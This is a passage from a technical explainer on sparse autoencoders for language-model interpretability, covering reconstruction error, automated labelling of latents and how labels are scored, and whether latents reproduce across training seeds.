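Marks and colleagues found that the reconstruction error, e, matters most in the residual stream. Their autoencoders for the small model Pythia-70M left only 1–15% of the variance in e. They tested how well a selected set of latents could reproduce the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. Removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model and limited its performance, whichever latents they kept. Removing the errors for attention and MLP outputs did less harm. Lieberum and colleagues saw a similar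 pattern in Gemma 2, even though the share of unexplained variance was about the same in all three places. They suggest this is because earlier layers communicate with later ones only through the residual stream, whereas each attention or MLP output is just a small addition to it.

The size of the loss also depends on the text. In Gemma 2, the increase was smallest on a collection of formulaic mathematics problems and largest on Europarl, a multilingual dataset. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the autoencoders did worse on Europarl because they were trained mostly on English.

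The best-known measurements come from Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 autoencoder, which has 16 million latents. It scored 98.2% on a scale where 0% means replacing the activations with zeros and 100% means leaving the model intact. But with the reconstructions in place, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with only about 10% of GPT-4's compute.

Both figures describe the same rise in loss. The first is

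(loss with zeros − loss with x̂) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

Replacing the residual stream with zeros removes nearly everything the model has computed about the text, so the loss becomes very high. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the original loss is 2 and the loss with zeros is 12. A score of 98.2% then means a loss of 2.18. The increase of 0.18 is tiny compared with the 10-point difference between the original loss and the loss with zeros.

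However, it is large by the standards of model training. The loss of a good language model falls slowly as developers add compute, so even a small reduction can require several times as much compute. The second figure uses this scale, which makes it more informative than the first, since nobody doubts that an autoencoder is better than zeros. The second figure does not mean that GPT-4 lost 90% of its abilities. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so the figure does not show which predictions got worse.

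Gao and colleagues found that, among autoencoders with the same L0, lower squared error predictably meant a smaller rise in loss. This relationship can fail to hold when the training objective changes. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) argue that squared error is the wrong goal, because a direction can account for a lot of variance but have little effect on the model's output. They trained autoencoders on GPT-2 small to preserve the model's final predictions instead of x. Such an autoencoder needed an average of 27.5 active latents for a loss increase of 0.144, compared with 69.4 in a standard autoencoder for almost the same increase.

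The new autoencoders, however, reconstructed the activations at later layers much worse, so the model may have been reaching similar predictions through a different computation. A small rise in loss is therefore not enough to show that the model is still doing the same computation. Braun and colleagues added a penalty for errors at those later layers. This version needed 36.8 active latents for a loss increase of 0.125, and its later activations were about as close to the original ones as with a standard autoencoder.

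### What is in the error?

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that much of the error e can be predicted from the activation vector x, so it isn't just random noise. They used about 247,000 activation vectors from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and the autoencoders released for them. For each autoencoder, they fitted the linear function of x that best predicted e. These functions explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance. Similar linear fits explained 70–95% of the variance in the error's squared length.

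This allows e to be split into two parts:

e = (the linear prediction from x) + (whatever remains)

Engels and colleagues call these the linear and nonlinear error. Shrinkage doesn't fully explain the linear error, although the Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the original vectors. If it did, the predicted error would point in almost the same direction as x, but the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.5.

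In the middle layers they examined, wider autoencoders with the same L0 had less linear error but roughly the same nonlinear error. They interpret this as wider dictionaries picking up features that smaller ones had missed, while still failing to capture something else in the activations. Gao and colleagues had already found that their scaling curves fit better when they included a constant amount of error that extra latents would never remove. In some other layers, the nonlinear error did shrink slightly as dictionaries grew, so the limit may vary by layer.

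To test whether the split was meaningful, Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on each part of the error from one Gemma autoencoder. The one trained on the linear part left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the one trained on the nonlinear part. The latents trained on the linear part also scored about 5 percentage points higher on an automated interpretability test. This supports the idea that the nonlinear part contains fewer ordinary features, but the difference is modest.

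Adding either part of the error back to the reconstruction improved the model's loss roughly in proportion to that part's size, so the nonlinear error also affects the model's performance.

Searching for a better code for each vector with the same dictionary, as in the iterative methods described earlier, reduced total unexplained variance by 3–5% but hardly changed the nonlinear error. The outputs of autoencoders on earlier parts of the model predicted somewhat more of this error, 4–14%. On this evidence, a wider dictionary of the same kind would probably not remove the error, although the prediction for very large dictionaries assumes that a trend continues beyond the sizes tested.

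It is less clear whether these reconstruction errors are unusually harmful. Engels and colleagues cite an earlier result in which the errors raised the loss more than random changes of the same length. The difference disappeared when later studies compared the errors with changes in the direction from one real activation vector to another. The model is more sensitive to changes along directions in which real activations vary than to random ones, and the errors may simply lie along those directions.

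### When 99.96% is a poor score

Explained variance can make the error look much smaller than it is. Language models often produce massive activations, extremely large values in a few coordinates on a few tokens. Delisle and Tan found that, in the middle layers of ten models, a single direction, the first principal component, accounted for 70–99.9% of the variance. An autoencoder can get a nearly perfect score by rebuilding that direction well, even if it rebuilds everything else badly.

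If w is that direction's share of the variance, the total unexplained share is

w × (share unexplained along that direction) + (1 − w) × (share unexplained elsewhere)

The first term is close to zero in practice. With w = 0.999, an autoencoder could miss a third of the variance outside the dominant direction and still leave only 0.03% of the total unexplained. Similarly, the autoencoders for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of that outside the dominant direction.

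Delisle and Tan propose subtracting the dominant direction from x before training and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards. With the same number of active latents, this reduced the error in the remaining directions by 33.9% for Qwen 2.5, but by only 0.8–4.9% for the other models tested. In the best case, replacing x with the reconstruction did 44% less damage to the language model.

Their standard autoencoders left 12–33% of the remaining variance unexplained with 64 active latents. These autoencoders were small, with four latents per dimension, and were trained on only five million tokens, so larger ones might do better. The problem with the metric doesn't depend on size, though, and it affects some released autoencoders far more than others. Delisle and Tan calculated how many times larger the unexplained share becomes when the dominant direction is excluded. The median ratio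 was 1.02–1.05 for the original Gemma Scope and two other suites, 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2, and 98.8 for Qwen-Scope. Removing extremely long vectors before testing, as the Qwen team had done before training, lowered the ratio for Qwen-Scope to about 1.03, although only about 0.8% of the vectors were removed.

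## How does a latent get its name, and what does the name establish?

Training an autoencoder produces latents with numbers but no names. The number is a latent's row in the dictionary, so latent 3,450 may have nothing in common with latent 3,451. To find out what a latent responds to, someone has to look at the texts that activate it. Dictionaries are too large for people to do this for every latent, so researchers usually have a language model write the labels.

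Bills, Cammarata and colleagues developed this method for neurons before anyone applied it to latents (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*, 2023). OpenAI released GPT-4's labels for every neuron in GPT-2, with a score for each, and described the labels as imperfect.

### From activating texts to a label

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version for latents. It works as follows:

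1. Run the language model and the autoencoder on 10 million tokens of text, and record where each latent is active.
2. For each latent, choose 40 passages of 32 tokens that activate it. Mark the active tokens and list how strongly each one activates the latent.
3. Ask another language model (they used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1) to describe briefly what the passages have in common.
4. Give the description to a language model along with new passages, and test whether it can tell which ones activate the latent.

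Peng and colleagues describe a variant that also gives the labelling model texts on which the latent has a low value, and has it identify something that only the high-value texts share.

One latent in the paper by Paulo and colleagues was active in phrases such as "will return to", "circle back" and "forced to retreat". Its label begins "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change, often indicating a return". The label fits these examples, but it also fits "walked into the shop", where the examples give no reason to expect the latent to be active.

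The label depends on which passages the labelling model is given. Paulo and colleagues found that the strongest examples alone gave concise, specific labels that often failed on weaker activations. Examples from the whole range of activation strengths gave labels that covered more cases but were sometimes too broad. Some latents had no examples because they were never active in the 10 million tokens of text used. In a 131,000-latent autoencoder for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, this was true of 15% of latents, but the share fell to 1% with text closer to the autoencoder's training data.

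The instructions given to the labelling model also affect the name. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, labelled 36,864 latents for SmolLM2, a small open model, using the 16 strongest contexts for each. They asked GPT-5 mini to complete the phrase "This neuron captures...", which presupposes that each latent captures something. Many of the labels are lists, such as one that covers file extensions, abbreviations and the words "eyes", "dry" and "nasal". That latent may respond to several unrelated patterns, or its examples may share a pattern that the labelling model missed. Several labels also mention the double angle brackets that the researchers had added to mark the active tokens, apparently because the labelling model took them for part of the text.

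### Precision and recall

A label can be too narrow or too broad. Its recall is the share of the latent's active tokens that fit the label. Its precision is the share of tokens fitting the label on which the latent is active.

Gao and colleagues discuss a unit from Bills and colleagues that is active on "stop" in "don't stop" and "can't stop". Suppose a test contains 1,000 tokens, of which 100 are "stop". Fifteen of these follow "don't" and five follow "can't", and the unit is active on exactly those 20.

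| Label | Tokens picked out | Of these, active | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 100 | 20 | 20% | 100% |
| "stop" after "don't" | 15 | 15 | 100% | 75% |
| "stop" after "don't" or "can't" | 20 | 20 | 100% | 100% |

The first label is wrong four times out of five, but it got a high score under simulation, a method that Bills and colleagues introduced. A language model reads the label and predicts how strongly the unit is active on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. If activations are simply on or off, the label "stop" has a correlation of 0.43 on these 1,000 tokens.

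However, simulation tests typically combine the unit's strongest examples with random passages, which rarely contain "stop". If we remove the 80 other uses of "stop" from the example, the correlation rises to 1 with the same label, because the test no longer includes the cases the label gets wrong. EleutherAI, the research group behind the open-source labelling software, likewise describes simulation as biased towards recall. Gao and colleagues warn that the problem gets worse as dictionaries grow, because latents in larger dictionaries are more specific, so a broad label is wrong more often.

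Measuring precision by simulation with GPT-4 would be very expensive, so Gao and colleagues tried a cheaper method. It cuts each activating text to the shortest ending that still activates the latent, then checks which of the remaining tokens matter. The resulting patterns serve as the label. For one latent, the patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56. For another, the figures were 0.06 and 0.05, so the patterns were almost useless for predicting when it was active. That latent could still have a meaning that fixed sequences of tokens can't express.

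### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues turned label scoring into a series of yes-or-no questions. In detection, a language model receives the label and a passage, and predicts whether the passage activates the latent anywhere. In fuzzing, some tokens are marked, and the model predicts whether they are the ones that activate the latent. A label that names the right word but misses the context can score well on fuzzing but worse on detection, so it helps to use both.

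Scoring by detection or fuzzing costs roughly $600–700 per 100,000 latents with Llama 3.1, compared with at least $3,600 for simulation. People also rated 81 of the labels, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores. This agreement is decent, but too weak to rely on for an individual latent.

Neither method would catch the mistake about "stop" unless the inactive passages included other uses of the word. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of inactive passages needs more work.

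The tests behind these scores also used equal numbers of active and inactive passages, but in ordinary text a latent is active in fewer than one passage in 10,000. Suppose predictions based on a label are right for 90% of passages of each kind. In a million ordinary passages, about 100 activate the latent, and 90 of those are correctly predicted to be active. So are 10% of the other 999,900, wrongly, which is 99,990 passages. The label's precision, meaning the share of passages predicted to be active that really are, is then below 0.1%, despite a detection score of 90%.

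### Intruder tests

A low score can mean that the latent has no clear meaning, or that the labelling model described it badly. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, avoid this ambiguity by leaving out the label. A judge sees five passages with some tokens highlighted. Four activate the latent, and the fifth, called the intruder, does not. If the judge finds the intruder more often than the 20% expected from guessing, the passages that activate the latent presumably have something recognisable in common.

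Paulo and Belrose themselves judged 56 latents from autoencoders for the smallest SmolLM2 model, and found the intruder 65% of the time on average. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs, although its scores were usually somewhat lower. The sample is small, but it suggests that most latents have a recognisable pattern and a substantial minority do not.

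In another version of the test, all five passages activated the latent, but the intruder activated it at a different strength. If each latent only indicated whether one feature was present, the judge should do no better than chance. Llama 3.1 found a weakly activating passage among strongly activating ones 51% of the time. A label based on a latent's strongest examples may therefore be wrong about its weak activations.

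Passing the test also doesn't show what the judge recognised. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) applied the test to a model that predicts protein structures, where the passages are stretches of amino acids. Of 141 latents, 17 passed, and the pass rate was much higher among latents that also appeared in other training runs. The researchers then replaced the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a simple rule based only on which amino acids were highlighted. The rule was right in 36.3% of trials, compared with 34.3% for Claude, and it passed 16 of the same 17 latents. Claude had probably noticed little more than the same amino acid recurring, which is a real property of the latents but less interesting than a biological function.

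Jedryszek and Crook also had Claude write labels for the latents that passed, in a separate step, and checked the labels against databases of known protein sites. They tested each claim about an amino acid separately from the claim about its context, such as being at a site that binds zinc. All the amino-acid claims held up, but only 11 of the 16 testable context claims did, so a label can name the right amino acid but get its context wrong. Conversely, one latent failed the intruder test, at 42%, even though its label about zinc was well supported.

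### The Arabic-script latent

Bricken and colleagues examined a few latents much more closely than automatic labelling does. The best-known is latent 3450 in the 4,096-latent autoencoder for their one-layer model, which responds to Arabic script, also used to write Farsi and Urdu. The script has its own ranges of character codes, so the researchers could test the label with a formula instead of a language model's judgement. The formula estimates how much more likely a piece of text is to appear in Arabic-script text than in the data as a whole.

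"Towards Monosemanticity" first tests the label's specificity, meaning whether the text is in Arabic script when the latent is active. Only 0.13% of the training tokens are in Arabic script, but they make up 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. This share rises from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5. The label is therefore least reliable for weak activations, which have less effect on the model's predictions.

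Sensitivity, conversely, is whether the latent is active when the text is in Arabic script. Latent 3450 was inactive on five examples of the prefix "al-", Arabic for "the", but latent 3134 was active in exactly those places. When a letter takes up two tokens, latent 3450 typically responds only to the second, while latent 3399 responds to the first. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between latent 3450 and the formula was 0.74. This is high, but several latents respond to Arabic script, so it would be misleading to call latent 3450 the model's representation of it.

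The next question was whether the latent affects the model's output as its label suggests, which training had ignored. Bricken and colleagues checked it in three ways:

- They calculated from the model's weights which next tokens the latent makes more likely. Most tokens were close to zero, but a separate group with high values consisted of Arabic characters and parts of them.
- They set the latent to zero in real texts. This made the model worse at predicting Arabic-script tokens, and in one example better at predicting a full stop.
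- They gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the latent at the highest value they had observed. The model's continuation then matched the label, instead of carrying on counting.

Finally, they checked that the autoencoder had not just rediscovered a neuron. The most similar neuron is the one from the first section that responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Many of the tokens it promotes most are Russian or Korean.

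This is strong evidence, but the researchers chose the latent partly because it was easy to test. Comparing a latent with a formula can also be misleading. A latent for base64 had a correlation of only 0.38 with its formula, mostly because the formula also matched hexadecimal strings, which activate a different latent. Some patterns, such as text about fantasy games, have no simple formula.

To assess more typical latents, one of the researchers scored examples from across the activation range, without knowing whether each came from a latent or a neuron. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. A score above 8 meant the unit seemed quite interpretable, and 0 meant he could not guess what it represented. The team also had Claude write labels from activating texts and used these labels to predict which tokens a latent makes more likely. The predictions were right 74% of the time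 for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. The texts that activate a latent are therefore a useful but limited guide to its effect on the model's output.

### Input labels and output labels

An input label describes the texts that activate a latent, and an output label describes how the latent changes what the model writes. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a unit that is active mainly on text about business competition but makes words related to war more likely. Neither label is enough alone, but together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

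Most of the paper's input labels came from public collections, including Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents. One method for making output labels multiplies a latent's direction by the model's unembedding matrix and has a language model describe the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. The other raises the latent's activation on random prompts and describes the tokens whose scores change most.

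They then tested both kinds of label. For the input test, a language model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the latent and five that should not. The label passed if the first five activated the latent more on average than the other five. For the output test, the researchers had the model being studied write three sets of texts, one with the latent held at a high value and two with a different random latent held high. A language model had to choose which set matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

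For autoencoders on Gemma 2's residual stream, about 57% of input labels passed the input test, which is fairly undemanding. Only 49% of them passed the output test, compared with 57% of the output labels based on the unembedding matrix. Combining both kinds of information raised the pass rate on each test by 6–10 percentage points over the best single method.

The researchers also compared the two labels by hand for 100 latents:

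| Relation between the two labels | Share of latents |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Different aspects that make sense together | 23% |
| Output label more general than input label | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

They only compared labels that had passed their tests, so the two may disagree more often among latents in general.

Some latents are much easier to describe by their effect on the model's output than by the texts that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 that makes the model produce words about reputation, but no simple description fits the texts that activate it. Its detection score was 0.6, barely above chance. Across the latents they tested, those with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly more predictable effects on the output. A low score for a description of a latent's inputs is therefore weak evidence that the latent is meaningless.

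Output labels can also help activate latents that appear to be dead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built prompts for 1,850 latents that Neuronpedia lists as never active, using the latents' output labels and the tokens those labels were based on. The prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream latents and 9% of the MLP latents.

The output test holds a latent at a high value on every token, which rarely happens in ordinary text. An output label may therefore correctly describe the effect of doing this but give little information about what the latent usually does.

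### How reliable are current labels?

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL and found that even the highest-confidence labels had high error rates and little or no causal efficacy. Labels for latents are better, but recent work still finds many faults in them.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) picked the most useful latent for each of a range of classification tasks and had GPT-4o label it. Some labels made sense. For example, the best latent for telling whether a historical figure was male responds to references to women. Other labels were incorrect, and some latents seemed unrelated to the task they were useful for.

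Vague wording is another problem because it makes a label hard to test. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaced free descriptions with a structured language for describing patterns. The resulting labels were as accurate as ordinary ones, but shorter and more consistent. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), an agent proposed competing labels and wrote prompts to tell them apart, which produced better labels than a single attempt. This is also the most direct way to fix the mistake about "stop", because an agent that suspects the label is too broad can test the word without "don't".

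Better labelling will not help with every latent. A 32-token passage can't show a pattern that depends on text several pages earlier. A latent that tracks a token's position in the text is hard to describe with words from the model's vocabulary. Paulo and Belrose also question whether an interpretable latent needs a short description, since a person may recognise a pattern without being able to describe it.

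A more demanding test would be to replace every latent activation with the value its label predicts, then see how well the language model still works. Bricken and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a simple version with 100,000 latents would cost $12,500–25,000 for one text of 4,096 tokens. Paulo and Belrose tried such a replacement and report mostly negative results. Labels that seem reasonable individually evidently leave out much of the information the model needs.

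### Labels as hypotheses

A label is a hypothesis about a latent, and it can turn out to be false. If the label "Arabic script" is accurate, latent 3450 will be active on a Farsi poem and inactive on a Hebrew one. If it is active on the Hebrew poem, the label is inaccurate and should be revised. This doesn't change the latent, because the autoencoder doesn't use the label in its computation.

The label could also be accurate even if the language model has no matching feature. Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the weights in a copy of their model and trained an autoencoder on that copy. Some of the autoencoder's latents still responded to single words such as "nature". The label "nature" would correctly describe what such a latent responds to, even though the shuffled model had learned nothing about nature.

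This is why "candidate feature" describes a labelled latent more accurately than "feature". The latent may correspond to something the model represents, but this still needs testing. Latent 3450 is a strong candidate because changing it changes the model's predictions in the way its label suggests. Most labelled latents have only been matched to a few dozen passages of text.

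## Would another training run find the same latents?

Training from different random starting weights can produce different dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the same MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents each. The two differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting weights. About 30% of the latents in one autoencoder had a counterpart in the other. Even a carefully tested label may therefore describe a latent that a second training run would not produce.

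### Matching latents between two runs

Because the order of the latents is arbitrary, Paulo and Belrose pair them across training runs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They pair the encoder rows and the decoder directions separately, using cosine similarity for both. A latent counts as shared if it has the same partner in both pairings and both similarities are at least 0.7 (an angle of about 45 degrees or less). They call the other latents orphans.

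In two autoencoders for the small model Pythia-160M, with 32,768 latents each, most pairs of latents were either clearly similar or clearly dissimilar, which makes the cut-off less arbitrary. By that cut-off, the two autoencoders shared 42% of their latents.

When Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders with nine different seeds, about 35% of the latents in one autoencoder had no counterpart in any of the others. This share fell slowly as they added runs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. If every run sampled from one fixed list of latents, the share should eventually fall to zero, but nine runs are too few to be sure that it levels off before then.

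Orphans tend to have worse labels than shared latents, but some are interpretable. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 on detection. The latent matched to it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to something unrelated. A single run therefore misses some patterns that another run would find.

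Sharing a seed can also make autoencoders look more alike. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every Gemma Scope autoencoder started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose think this probably explains why other researchers could match latents between adjacent layers of Gemma 2.

### Ninety-six runs

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each individual latent is to reappear. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active per token. All 96 saw the same billion tokens in the same order. For each latent in one autoencoder, the researchers checked whether any latent in each of the other 95 had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The latent's reappearance rate is

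(number of other runs with a match) / 95

On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% were unstable, meaning that they reappeared in at most 5%. If every latent had the same 75% chance of reappearing in each run, almost none would be at either extreme. Whether a latent reappears therefore depends much more on which latent it is than on chance.

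Stable and unstable latents respond to different kinds of pattern. Unstable latents often respond to spelling, such as words that begin with "Tor", while some stable ones respond to reflexive pronouns or the phrase "no longer". The word "substring" occurs in 39% of the labels of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable latents, while "phrase" occurs in 4% and 32%, respectively. In a test with 100 labels, GPT-5 told the two kinds apart from their labels alone with 88% accuracy.

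Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much stable latents (those that other runs also find) and unstable latents matter by setting groups of each to zero. They removed four times as many unstable latents because those are active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable latents). Removing the stable latents still did far more damage, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions when the reconstruction replaced its activations. Most of what the autoencoder captures is therefore in the stable latents.

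They also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. As with the shuffled model described earlier, some latents still had good labels, but the share of stable latents fell sharply. Whether a latent reappears in another autoencoder therefore depends on structure that GPT-2 learned in training.

### Why 30% and 0.75 are not comparable

The two papers define a match differently, so their figures don't show that reproducibility more than doubled. Gerasimov and colleagues compare only decoder directions, whereas Paulo and Belrose also require the encoder rows to match. The average reappearance rate is still the right figure to compare with 30%, since it equals the average share of latents that two runs have in common. The 52% is a much stricter measure, because those latents had to reappear in nearly every run.

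The autoencoders differ too. One pair had 131,000 latents and was trained on an MLP layer in a model with 8 billion parameters. The others had an eighth as many latents and were trained on the residual stream of a much smaller model. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between autoencoders with more latents, so some of the gap probably comes from the number of latents.

Gerasimov and colleagues let several latents match the same counterpart. This difference hardly matters, because they matched almost exactly the same latents when they switched to one-to-one pairing. Nobody has applied one definition to both sets of autoencoders, so we can't say how much of the gap comes from the definitions and how much from the models.

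### Why the L1 penalty gives more stable latents

Both papers found that autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty agree more between seeds than TopK autoencoders do. The table shows results from Gerasimov and colleagues for GPT-2 at layer 7, using autoencoders with 16,384 latents and similar numbers of active latents.

| Sparsity rule | Average active latents | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
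|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |

Paulo and Belrose report the difference without explaining it. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the penalty leaves fewer solutions that are nearly equally good.

For example, suppose the activation vectors lie in a plane and all point between 30 and 60 degrees, and a TopK autoencoder has two latents and k = 2, so both can be active. Directions at 0 and 90 degrees can rebuild every vector exactly, and so can directions at 30 and 60 degrees, or at 10 and 75. All these dictionaries have a loss of zero, so the starting weights decide which one training finds.

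The L1 penalty, however, is lower for one of them. With directions at 0 and 90 degrees, a vector of length 1 at 45 degrees has the code (0.71, 0.71) and a penalty of 1.41λ. With directions at 30 and 60 degrees, its code is (0.52, 0.52) and the penalty is 1.04λ. The narrower pair gives a lower penalty for every vector in the data, so the L1 term pushes training towards it from any starting point.

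A larger k makes TopK less stable, which fits this explanation, because more active latents allow more ways to build the same vector. The share of unstable latents rose from 5.3% at k = 32 to 11.8% at k = 80. The L1 autoencoder was more stable but less accurate. At about 60 active latents, it left 16.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 10.8% for TopK.

### What do the unstable latents have in common?

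A latent might not reappear because the second run missed that part of the activation space, or because it described the same part with different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation.

They first estimated that the directions of unstable latents spread over 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for an equal number of stable latents. They then found the subspace that best fits the unstable directions from one run. It fit the unstable directions from another run nearly as well as that run's own best-fitting subspace did. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents by their directions in one run was also almost as accurate on another run. Unstable latents from different runs evidently lie in much the same region, but divide it up differently.

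However, the region has about 450–500 dimensions, so two sets of directions within it can differ greatly.

The researchers reproduced the effect with artificial data. They generated vectors in 32 dimensions from 100 known directions. Eighty of these could point anywhere in the space, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Different runs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the reappearance rate for the 20 was only about 0.25. Twenty directions spread around a plane would almost certainly come within 45 degrees of their counterparts, so the latents probably also mixed in directions from outside the plane. The experiment shows that crowding directions into a small subspace is enough to make latents unstable but, as Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge, not that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

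### Larger dictionaries split latents

Changing the dictionary's size also changes the latents, even if the data stay the same. The three base64 latents mentioned earlier replaced a single latent in a smaller dictionary, an example of feature splitting.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that splitting follows from the training objective. Suppose an activation vector is (3, 4) and the dictionary has the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). The two latents have activations of 3 and 4, so the L1 penalty is 7λ. A single latent with the direction (0.6, 0.8) could reconstruct the vector with an activation of 5, reducing the penalty to 5λ. A single latent would also reduce the penalty for any other vector that needs two latents with different directions, so an autoencoder with spare latents can always lower its loss by adding a more specific one.

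Splitting stops only when each ray of data has its own latent. A ray is a half-line starting at the bias b. Vectors on the same ray differ only in their distance from b, so one latent can represent them all. Vectors very close to b need no latent.

Dorrell also explains why a dictionary rarely has both a general latent and a more specific one. A "labrador" latent would be active only when a "dog" latent was active too, and the best dictionary never contains such a pair. It has separate latents for labradors and for other dogs, which is also the arrangement that absorption produces. Dorrell tested the theory's conditions on 3,700 latents of an autoencoder for GPT-2 small and found no pair that broke them on text like its training data, but some pairs did on French text and computer code. The lack of a general dog latent in a large dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model has no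 such feature.

The theory describes an ideal dictionary with an L1 penalty and no encoder to limit it, so it may not fully apply to TopK autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose attribute seed dependence to the many local optima of the loss, which are solutions that no small change can improve. Dorrell proves that with enough latents every local optimum is as good as the best solution, but the guarantee requires about N²/2 latents for N activation vectors, or more than 10¹⁹ latents for eight billion vectors.

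At realistic sizes, enlarging the dictionary has mixed effects on reproducibility. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap between seeds fell as dictionaries grew. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the share of unstable latents rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M but fell from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2. A larger dictionary has more candidates for a match, which may hide some of the instability.

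*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) argues against treating latents as a model's basic units, based on the effect of dictionary size. A canonical set of units would be unique and complete, and none of its members would break down further. The paper tests completeness by stitching, or moving latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some of the added latents improve the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. Others can only replace existing latents that behave similarly.

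The paper tests whether latents break down further by decomposing their directions into the meta-latents mentioned earlier. For example, the direction of a latent for Einstein decomposes into directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The paper concludes that researchers should choose a dictionary size that suits their task.

The argument against completeness is strong, and Dorrell's result strengthens it by suggesting that there is no natural size at which splitting would stop. The Einstein example is weaker evidence because it shows only that one direction is close to a sum of others. The model could still use the Einstein direction as a single unit.

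### When is a sparse code unique?

Even with a fixed dictionary, two different codes can describe the same vector, as in the earlier example of three directions in a plane. Mathematicians have worked out when this cannot happen.

Suppose that two different codes, each with at most k active latents, decode to the same vector. Their difference has at most 2k non-zero entries, and the weighted sum of directions it describes is zero, so there must be a set of at most 2k directions in which one is a weighted sum of the others. The size of the smallest such set is the dictionary's spark. As Wang and colleagues explain, if the spark is greater than 2k, every code with at most k active latents is unique.

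Real reconstructions are only approximate, so directions that nearly cancel cause almost as much trouble as those that cancel exactly. The restricted isometry property deals with this. It requires that, for every sufficiently sparse list of numbers z,

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dᵀz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

where δ is a small number. In plain terms, decoding must roughly preserve length, so any small group of directions has to be nearly perpendicular. If we apply this to the difference between two codes, it means that very different codes cannot have nearly the same reconstruction. The three directions in a plane fail badly, because (1, 1, 1) has a squared length of 3 but decodes to zero.

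A large dictionary has too many groups of directions to check them all. Nelson and colleagues therefore require the property only for combinations of latents that occur together in the data or in the codes of two different inputs. They prove that if two autoencoders meet this weaker condition, reconstruct well and see data that is varied enough, their dictionaries and codes must be nearly the same, apart from the order and sign of the latents. When they later checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics, they found that their assumption about variety was too weak and strengthened it.

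Some of the variation between seeds arises because training fails to find the sparse solution even when there is only one. Wang and colleagues generated data from 100 random directions in 80 dimensions, with five active at a time, which makes the sparse codes almost certainly unique. Latents from ordinary TopK autoencoders trained with different seeds still had an average similarity of only 0.57 to each other after matching, and 0.48 to the true directions.

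### A stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes

Nelson and colleagues also prove that two runs can have exactly the same dictionary and still produce different codes. Their proof constructs a dictionary with four directions in one plane, such as

(1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45), (0.45, 0.89)

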